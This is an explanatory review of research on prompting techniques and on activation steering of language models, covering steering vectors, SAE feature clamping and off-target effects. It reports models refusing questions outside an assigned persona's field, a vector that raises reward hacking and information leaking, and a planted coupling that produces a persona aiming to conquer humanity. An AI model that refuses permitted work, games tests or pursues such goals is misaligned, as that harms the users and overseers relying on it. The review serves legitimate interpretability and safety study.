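In 16 of the 20 published comparisons the researchers examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer as well, so the baseline may have included the reasoning it was meant to exclude. Many models do this. When the researchers told 29 open models never to show any working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

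As a remedy, the researchers forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the final answer into the model's reply and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. They tested requested and forced direct answers on 398 competition mathematics questions, using the commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting scored 2.7 points higher than the requested direct answers and 16.0 points higher than the forced ones.

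Answer length accounts for most of this gap. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max wrote a long reply 79% of the time. If long replies are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short replies are as accurate as forced ones, the step-by-step instruction can only help with the remaining 21%. That would give a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Forcing an answer by starting the reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer, so the true benefit of reasoning on these questions may not be exactly 16 points. Across the 29 open models, switching the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

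So the phrase has lost value mainly because newer models reason in steps without being told. The reasoning itself can still help a lot. Preet and colleagues found that turning on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, about three times what any phrase had added for the ordinary models, but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for steps is still sensible with a model that would otherwise answer at once, but it is mostly unnecessary with models that reason by default.

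### Threats, tips and manners

In the third Wharton report, "I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?", Wharton Generative AI Labs found that neither threats nor offers of a tip significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. Results on individual questions again changed dramatically, but the group found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. This fails the second test of an engineering science, predictive power, even where the effects are large.

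Research on rude prompts shows how a small trial can turn into advice. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two answers out of 50. Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later ran a larger test, reported in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, with 570 questions, seven tones, four models and ten runs. GPT-4o scored 88.5% with very polite prompts and 88.2% with very rude ones, so the advantage of rudeness had disappeared. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency, with very rude prompts doing worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons.

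The bigger test also included a threat to wipe the model's environment and terminate it permanently. Compared with a neutral prompt, the threat raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GPT-4o and 0.5 on GPT-5-nano, but lowered it by 1.6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.2 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Because the effect was positive on OpenAI's models and negative on Google's, it is a poor basis for a general rule.

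The prompts had a larger effect on the length of replies, and therefore on their cost. Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one. Tone may not have caused the difference, because the prompts also contained different instructions. The rude prompt included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the polite one included an instruction to evaluate the question carefully. A test of tone would have to keep such instructions the same.

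### Expert personas

For the fourth report, the Wharton group tested six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law, with 25 attempts at each. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, telling a model that it was an expert gave no consistent gain in accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Asking models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models told they were the wrong kind of expert sometimes followed the persona and missed correct answers by refusing questions outside their supposed field, in some cases on more than 10 of the 25 attempts.

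Multiple-choice questions may not show the benefits of assigning a role, since people often assign one to get a different kind of text. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared requests from real chat logs that included a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on heart failure, with copies that left the role out. Both versions had the same extra rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The role made the content more expert in most of the eight models, by 18 to 20 points on the rating scale in four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

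All eight models broke more of the extra rules with a persona, and their instruction-following scores fell by 17 to 30 points. The evidence for this loss is stronger than for the gain in expertise, because a program checked the rules while an LLM judge rated expertise. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions, where expert roles made answers deeper but less clear.

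*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) adds a possible reason why results differ between models. When given a persona, models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on factual questions, but they also gained more on safety tests, where the persona was a "Safety Monitor". If this pattern holds, better instruction-following won't make personas harmless. Expert personas no longer work for getting more correct answers, but they can still change register, depth and emphasis, provided that someone checks the other instructions.

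### Asking for a skeptical or a supportive analysis

People also worry that a leading prompt will produce the conclusion it hints at. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues tested this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), as part of a project they preregistered in June 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data of 180 published studies. For each study, the model wrote and ran its own statistical code and decided whether the data supported the paper's central claim. It analyzed each study five times, and the majority verdict counted.

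The prompt came in three versions. One was neutral, one told the model to act as a supportive reviewer who expected the claim to hold up, and one told it to act as a skeptical reviewer. The model's verdict matched the original study's conclusion in 82% of cases with the supportive prompt, 80% with the neutral one and 77% with the skeptical one. Its estimate of the effect came close to the published figure in 24% of studies with the supportive and neutral prompts and 28% with the skeptical one.

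Holtdirk and colleagues find no clear evidence that the framing mattered. A small effect remains possible, because the five-point gap between the supportive and skeptical prompts, which corresponds to eight or nine studies, is in the expected direction. Majority voting could also hide some change, since a study whose support dropped from five votes to three would keep the same verdict. The result is still reassuring for people who use a model this way. But it may partly depend on the task, in which the model had to compute its answer from data, and it doesn't show that framing is harmless when a model gives an opinion.

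### Worked examples and model families

Before researchers tried the bare phrase "let's think step by step", they got models to reason by putting worked solutions in the prompt. This older advice has held up less well. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples from a dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. The most advanced of them scored lower even with examples written by a model than with no examples. The suggested explanation is that the examples distract the model, which has to fit its answer to their style and format and gets little useful guidance in return. Researchers who still use such examples as their standard baseline will underestimate current models and make new methods look better than they are.

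How quickly advice expires also seems to depend on the model family. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five prompting techniques on three pairs of older and newer models, using 218 Python functions that the models had to write. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse. Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from examples, and from prompts that combined correct examples with deliberately wrong explanations. The Mistral results were mixed, and harder to interpret because the newer model was also far larger. All of these models are now old, so the results offer little guidance on prompting current ones. But an operator who had removed the examples from a Qwen2.5 prompt because they no longer helped GPT-4o would have gotten worse code.

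## Experiments that test steering vectors input by input

In the Wharton trials, "please" helped on some questions, hurt on others and made no difference on average. The effect of a steering vector also varies between inputs, but this is easier to miss because the average effect is often clearly in the intended direction. Researchers have to measure the effect on each input to find out how many shifted in the opposite direction. Most experiments of this kind apply contrastive activation addition (CAA) to multiple-choice questions, because the model's preference between the answers to a single question can be measured as a number without a judge.

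### How to make and apply a CAA vector

CAA starts with pairs of texts, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. For the behavior of believing that no humans are watching, one question in the usual test sets is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Option A is "No" and option B is "Yes", so B matches the behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers turn such a question into a pair. They append the matching answer to the question to make the positive sample, and the other answer to make the negative one.

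The researcher then runs the model on both samples and records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations for pair i, the vector is their mean difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

A vector made from a single pair would be poor because it would also include the difference between the letters A and B. Researchers randomize which letter matches the behavior, so the letter difference should largely cancel out over many pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the method, uses hundreds of varied pairs to reduce such noise.

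Researchers choose the layer by steering at every layer on a set of validation questions and keeping the one with the largest effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that this layer was between a third and half of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 7B.

Finally, the researcher adds αv while the model answers new questions. The original method adds it at every token after the prompt, while some later tests add it only at the last token of the question. Since v is the average gap between the two kinds of sample, a strength of 1 moves the activation by that gap. A negative strength should suppress the behavior.

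### One slope for each input

The model's leaning on a question is its propensity:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

Here y₊ is the answer that matches the behavior and y₋ is the other one. The model gives both answers equal probability when m is 0 and gives y₊ the higher probability when m is positive.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured m at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope, the change in m per unit of strength, steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it is meant to produce.

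Take three made-up inputs.

| Input | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The average slope is positive, at 0.5, but m moves the wrong way for one input in three, input C. Fitting a line to the average m also gives 0.5, because the slope of the average line is the average of the slopes. Someone who reports only this number can't detect the failure on input C.

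Without steering, the model prefers the matching answer on B and C, and at a strength of 1 it does so on A and B. The total is still two out of three, although the preferred answer changed on both A and C. An operator who cares about a particular customer's question needs to know the slope for that kind of question and how far m is from zero without steering.

### Forty datasets and two models

Before 2024, papers on steering mostly reported averages, and the results looked promising. Tan and colleagues' study was the first to report slopes for single inputs. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, count it among the works that dampened early optimism.

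The study covered 40 datasets. Most came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about personas and attitudes, such as religious belief, political views and the desire for power. The others tested sycophancy and truthfulness. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat, which earlier work had used, and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which is twice the size and has a different design and training data.

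Every behavior had inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets the vector steered almost half of the inputs backwards. A vector unrelated to the behavior would also steer about half of the inputs backwards, but its slopes would be scattered around zero. The measured slopes were not always scattered this way. On a dataset about preferring quick rewards, they formed two separate clusters. In some datasets one of the clusters was negative, which means that the vector had a real effect on both groups of inputs, in opposite directions.

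Tan and colleagues found that steering moved close to half of the inputs backward on particular datasets. On others, the median slope was high and most inputs were close to it. People sometimes cite the study for a general failure rate. For example, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of backward-steered inputs at 30 to 50%.

A badly chosen layer could have explained the worst results, so Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets that steered worst. They found the same layer for almost all of them. The two models also largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their average slopes. The researchers conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They leave open whether the difficult datasets are too small or poorly written, or whether the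 model has no single direction for those behaviors.

### Vectors that are partly about the answer "Yes"

Some of the backward steering had a simple pattern. In many datasets, the vector worked much better when the matching answer was in a particular position, or was a particular word. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. We can write it as

slope = c + b·t

where t is 1 if the matching answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The number c is the part of the effect that follows the behavior, and b is the part that follows the word. With c = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the slope is 1.0 on every question whose matching answer is "Yes" and −0.4 on every question whose matching answer is "No". If the test set has equally many of each, b cancels out and the average slope is 0.3. This looks like a modest success for the behavior, when the vector mostly makes the model say yes.

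Batch calibration can correct the bias towards certain answers that a model has before any steering. But it can't remove a steerability bias, because it only moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the pairs when they built the vectors, and the steerability bias remained.

Both models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", but the letter they were easier to steer towards varied by dataset. In some datasets, the letter and the word accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Where the bias is strong, it undermines the claim that the vector steers a concept, because a vector named after a belief may change answers about that belief partly by changing how readily the model picks a word.

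### When the prompt changes

An operator would build a steering vector once and then use it under many prompts. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions for or against the target behavior to the user's message or the operator's system message. One such instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans".

Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one too. The rank correlation between the old and new slopes was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the new slopes were smaller on average, particularly for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want a vector to produce behavior the model would not show by itself.

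The high correlations suggest trying a vector in a few contexts before relying on it, since one that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. A fuller evaluation would also measure damage to unrelated abilities, use benchmarks on which other methods have been scored, and have the model write freely, hold a conversation or carry out a task. Researchers also have good reason to try methods that do more than add one fixed direction, and to develop a theory of when adding one should work. Research from 2026 has pursued some of these ideas.

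### Averages that repeat, and what they cost

Raj's study tests seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj used one set of questions to choose a layer and a strength for each vector, fixed them, and then tested the vector on new questions. Across 109 such settings, steering changed the average probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. The settings ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

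Raj compared the CAA vectors with three controls. The first was a random vector of the same length. The second was computed from the same pairs, but with a 50% chance of swapping the positive and negative samples in each pair. The third was a random vector scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did. All three had an average effect close to zero, which strongly supports the output claim.

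These results are consistent with the earlier study, because a vector's average effect can be highly reproducible even when its effect on the next input is hard to predict. If a third of the inputs in a large pool move backwards, about a third of any fresh sample will too, so the average will be nearly the same each time.

Raj also asked how strongly a researcher can steer before the model gets worse at other things. He allowed only strengths at which a cautious estimate of the drop on each of three general benchmarks stayed within a limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, 23 of 24 still changed the behavior, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. Statistical uncertainty may explain part of this failure, because a 1-point limit is hard to verify with about 1,500 questions.

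The limit protected only the abilities that the three benchmarks tested. Under the 3-point settings, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, which were not among the benchmarks, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

### Attempts to steer fewer inputs backwards

Several 2026 methods target the inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Its method gives each prompt its own steering strength. Averaged over ten datasets, it moved 74% of prompts in the intended direction, compared with 49% for CAA.

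This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method chooses each strength using the same outcome that the experiment reports. For each prompt, it draws five candidate strengths, measures how far each one moves the two answers apart, and uses those measurements to choose one. Picking the best of five would raise the score even if the rule for proposing strengths were useless. An operator whose model is writing a letter could not choose this way, because there is no pair of labelled answers to check against. Even with this selection, steering failed to move the answers in the right direction for about a quarter of the prompts.

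Azizi and colleagues instead analyze the vector itself, estimating how sharply the model's output responds to small changes of the vector in different directions. A tiny change causes large, erratic swings in "sharp" directions but has little effect in "flat" ones. They then kept only the part of the CAA vector that lay in the flattest directions. The resulting vector had the lowest share of backward-steered inputs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and in one of them it steered no inputs backward.

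However, Azizi and colleagues count an input as backward when the steered model finds the unwanted token more likely than the wanted one. Their count therefore depends on where the input started as well as on how the vector moved it. At a strength of 0.5, input A in the table above would have an m of −0.4 and count as backward, although the vector had moved it a long way toward the wanted token. Input C would have an m of 0.05 and count as a success. By this measure, random vectors steered 60 to 86% of inputs backward in most conditions, so the figures aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues' shares.

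For free writing, they recommend the opposite operation, which removes the sharp part and keeps everything else. This changes the vector very little and hardly affects the first token, but it gave better text than plain CAA in all 25 conditions they tested. The difference was largest for refusing harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering. A CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal reduced this to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised it to 88–98%. Their baseline may have been unusually poor, however, because they built each CAA vector from only 20 pairs, where the original method uses hundreds.

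More data might not fix every vector that points the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the output of attention heads that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added. The subtraction in CAA finds a direction that separates two sets of examples, but researchers can only learn whether adding it produces the behavior by steering with it. *IDEEA* (2026) selects a direction for each input, rather than using a single one, by matching the input to clusters of activations.

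Some methods improve on CAA, but none of these results shows a clear fall in the share of inputs with negative slopes when the method has no access to the answers. This would be easy to test, because Tan and colleagues' measure needs only two labelled answers per question and a few steering strengths. Bhattarai and Alhanai have already measured the same slope on six newer models and 38 datasets, but to study what makes a dataset steerable.

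### Where the vector comes from

Researchers usually build steering vectors from activations collected on text that already shows the behavior. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested whether this is a good idea. They applied the vector the same way each time and changed only the text and token from which they read the activations, a choice they call activation source selection.

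The experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviors, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, filling the reply with emojis, refusing every request or talking nonsense. The steered models answered ordinary questions, for example about what helps when feeling stuck. A reply counted as a success if an LLM judge found that it showed the target behavior and was still readable. The table gives the success rate, averaged over the three models.

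| Text that supplied the activations | Final token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source of activations is the last token before the model replies, when the prompt includes an instruction to use emojis but no emoji has appeared yet. An answer full of emojis, without the instruction, is among the worst sources. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations are useful when the model is about to do something, and much less useful when they record what it has already done.

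Vectors taken from answers sometimes work too, which seems to count against this. Their explanation is that a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to write more angry text, so the average over its tokens includes some preparation. They checked this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has nothing left to do once it has answered. In these tasks, vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. They also took the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer and removed the part that pointed in the "about to do it" direction, which lowered success by 8 to 22 points.

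Ordinary CAA reads the activation at an answer letter that the researcher supplies. This resembles the weak 24.8% case, but only loosely, because a letter is just the beginning of an answer. Changing which token supplies the activations can double the success rate, so anyone repeating a steering result needs to know exactly which token the original experiment used.

Suppose a prompt asks for answers about dogs and ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" prepares the word "dog", but it also reflects the topic of stress and the unfinished sentence. The researchers therefore propose subtracting the activation that the same ending produces without the instructions about dogs. For vectors made by averaging, using this in place of ordinary negative examples raised success from 60% to 86% on Gemma 2, from 35% to 55% on Llama 3.1 and from 58% to 73% on Qwen2.5.

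All these figures use the layers and strength that scored best on the test questions, so an operator should expect lower ones. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, reading the last token before the reply still scored 20 to 29 points higher than averaging over an answer, depending on the model. Success rates also give less detail than slopes, because a failed reply may mean that the vector did nothing, pushed the wrong way, or pushed so hard that the text became incoherent.

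### From choosing a letter to writing a reply

A multiple-choice test measures only one token, the letter of the model's answer. In free writing the model produces hundreds of tokens, the vector can act on each one, and every token builds on text the vector has already changed. A multiple-choice test therefore can't detect repetition, rambling or a reply that never ends, and it can't measure traits like rhyme. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that a model's choice of letter generally agrees with what it writes, and they name the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

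Raj tested the agreement directly by having the four models, at the 3-point settings, reply freely to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. An LLM judge then rated how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

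Only the sycophancy vector worked in both directions. The refusal vector could reduce refusal but not increase it, and the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination whichever way Raj applied it. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In 12 of the 288 sets of three replies, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and a test that reads only one letter of each reply would have missed them.

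In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering closer to everyday use. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences and applied them to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On short questions like those used to build the vectors, steering worked well in both models for some traits, including bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, and a formal or informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and the third person were among the worst in both. The researchers suggest that vectors suit traits that affect the whole text and that models often show without steering. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but a vector is applied equally at every token.

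Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors for summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. Some of this change may come from the measurement, because they scored the short answers with one judge on a scale from 0 to 100 and the summaries and emails with another on a scale from −2 to 2. A fairer comparison would use the same judge for all three.

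Combining two vectors reduced the expression of each trait with every method tested. With a single vector, expression scored about 75 out of 100 on Qwen and 72 on Llama. With two, the average fell by 20 to 40 points on Qwen and by 16 to 26 on Llama. The method that kept the most expression on Llama produced text with a coherence score of 56, below the 75 that the researchers required when they tuned single vectors. With four vectors on the summaries and emails, most methods produced text that no longer expressed the traits.

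Geometry accounts for part of this loss. One of the methods scales each vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed α. If the n vectors are at right angles, each trait receives a push of only α/n, and the total push has length α/√n. With four traits, each gets a quarter of the original push, while the activation as a whole moves half as far. This would explain why coherence improved under this method as the researchers added traits, even though the traits faded. Raising α would strengthen the traits again, but it would also move the activation further from its normal range, so the operator would have to retune α for each new combination.

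## Experiments that change a named concept inside the model

Researchers name a vector after the examples they chose to make it, so one made from rhyming and unrhyming answers is called a rhyme vector. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of unlabeled directions, which someone names afterwards. Either way, the name commits the researcher to the concept claim as well as the output claim. The concept claim would be undermined if the direction existed in only one of several SAEs trained on the same model, if it carried other concepts with it, or if the model didn't use it when nobody was steering.

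### Clamping one feature

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. In the SAEs that *Steering LLMs?* uses, it keeps a value only if the value reaches a learned threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j:

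ĥ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Training makes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while penalizing the SAE for using many features at once. The rebuilt activation is never perfect, so passing it on to the next layer would disturb the model even if nobody changed a feature. *Steering LLMs?* describes a way around this. To fix feature f at a value α, which researchers call clamping, they first compute the error e = h − ĥ. They then replace z_f with α, decode, and add the error back:

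h′ = ĥ(z with z_f = α) + e

Since the decoder only adds terms together, everything except feature f cancels out:

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

Clamping is therefore the same as adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If α is 10, clamping adds the vector with strength 7 at a token where the feature already has a strength of 3, and with strength 10 at a token where the feature is inactive. Clamping to 0 removes the feature where it is active and leaves other tokens unchanged.

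### How a feature gets its name

A language model usually writes the labels. It reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description, such as "comparative adjectives, often followed by *than*". To score the description, a model given only that description predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The more often it is right, the higher the score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure under the name AutoInterp.

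*Steering LLMs?* instead takes its labels from people, using the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, the method measures the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active and predicts a tag when that share passes a threshold. It keeps the pairs of feature and tag for which the predictions best match the users' tags.

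Both methods name a feature after the text that activates it, and which text activates it depends on the encoder. Steering uses the decoder direction, which may not produce the kind of text that the encoder detects. *Steering LLMs?* therefore also discards features with a low "output score", a rough estimate of how well a feature steers, before choosing the final labels.

### Whether a second dictionary has the same features

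Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Features have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that gives each feature in one dictionary a single partner in the other and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

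Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the fraction of features unique to one dictionary, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was higher with an older SAE design and lower with larger dictionaries.

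Some of the missing features looked good. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. An operator looking for the citation feature would have found it in the first run's dictionary, but would probably have concluded from the second run's that the model had no such concept.

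Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* why that conclusion would be premature. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature came back. On average, features came back about 75% of the time under a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. Deleting a set of stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

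The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. For example, if three features in one run point along perpendicular axes, a feature in a second run could lie exactly between them, with a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each. The second run's SAE has divided the same region differently, so this feature has no match under the 0.7 rule, even though the three original features together reproduce it perfectly.

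A feature's description can help predict whether the feature is unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it was trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common design, the share of features with a close match in the reference was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. Yet even the SAE trained on the least data rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction, a standard check on an SAE, is a poor guide to whether its features would reappear in one trained on more data. Features that matched only moderately could have unrelated labels.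 In one pair, one feature was labeled as medical topics and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

This doesn't undermine the claim about outputs, because anyone with the same model and dictionary can clamp the same feature again. But it does weaken the idea that each feature is a unit the model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space.

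### What else changes

Researchers call it an off-target effect when turning up one concept also changes others. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and others, was an early attempt to measure these effects. Anthropic had already shown that turning up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, but a few such examples could not show what else had changed. The new study measured how steering each of 29 features related to social bias and politics affected results on tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

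The first result was that, for all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range is useful to anyone working with this dictionary, but it doesn't carry over to others. *Steering LLMs?*, for example, tried strengths from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2.

Within the range, many features did roughly what their labels suggested. Raising "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9. Raising "Gender bias awareness" increased the age bias score by 13% and the gender bias score by 10%, although an operator might expect from the name that it would reduce gender bias. Anthropic points out that its automated labels describe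 the topic of the text that activates a feature, so an operator can't tell from the label whether turning the feature up will produce more bias or less.

One encouraging exception was a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance", which lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test without reducing accuracy on it. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, with only ten samples for each, on a model that is now old. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar problems in Phi-3 Mini, where steering with features made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

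The immigration result has at least two possible explanations. The "anti-abortion" direction could also represent conservative politics in general. Or it could represent only opposition to abortion, and later layers could connect the two opinions because they often occur together in the training text. A better dictionary might fix the first problem but not the second.

A forum post, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, shows how easily a mixture can arise. Its vector for Qwen3.6-27B came from prompts announcing that a script would check the answer, minus prompts announcing that a person would rate it. Adding this vector made the model's behavior worse on several safety tests. A commenter noticed that the prompts differed in two ways, since the script looked for a correct answer and the person for a good one. The commenter then wrote prompts for all four combinations of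 a machine (M) or human (H) grader with correctness (C) or quality (Q) as the criterion, and computed two directions from their activations:

evaluator = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The "automated grader" vector, which was the contrast MC − HQ in the original post, was therefore the sum of two concepts, one for the evaluator and one for the criterion. The commenter removed the overlap between the two parts and steered with each at a strength of 0.3. On a measure of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task), the original vector scored 32, the evaluator part 30, the criterion part 16 and a random vector of equal length 14, so the name seems justified here. But on a test of whether the model leaks information, the original and both parts all gave rates of 90 to 92%, and the random vector gave 94% when subtracted, which supports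 no particular name. The commenter described the test as rushed and used only one random vector, but the check is easy to run and could be applied to most named vectors.

### A coupling planted on purpose

Nobody knows how Claude 3 Sonnet came to connect abortion with immigration. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating a connection themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A second loves owls and acacia trees, and a third is interested in quantum mechanics and aims to conquer humanity. After this training, the model showed little sign of either behavior.

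The researchers then made a steering vector for the first behavior only, following the method in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues on monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. They used five prompts to elicit the trait and five to elicit something contrasting, such as a love of eagles instead of owls. The model wrote 500 replies to each group of prompts, and an LLM judge removed those that didn't fit their prompt. The remaining steps were the same as for CAA, except that the model had written the examples itself and the means covered all the tokens of each reply.

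Adding the vector produced the first behavior in every reply at the best settings. It also produced the second behavior in up to 60% of replies for the acacia trees, 90% for conquering humanity and 70% for discouraging friendships. The same kind of steering had no such effect in a model not trained on the documents.

To find out whether the vector was a mixture, Hahm and colleagues made a second vector for the unwanted behavior and subtracted its share from the first:

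v_A′ = v_A − ((v_A · v_B) / (v_B · v_B)) v_B

The result is at right angles to v_B, so it no longer pushes directly towards the second behavior, but that behavior still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of replies. At least in this model, then, a direction can have no measured overlap with another concept and still produce it, because the two are connected later in the computation. Ordinary prompts asking the model to show the first behavior also produced the second, in 45 to 56% of replies.

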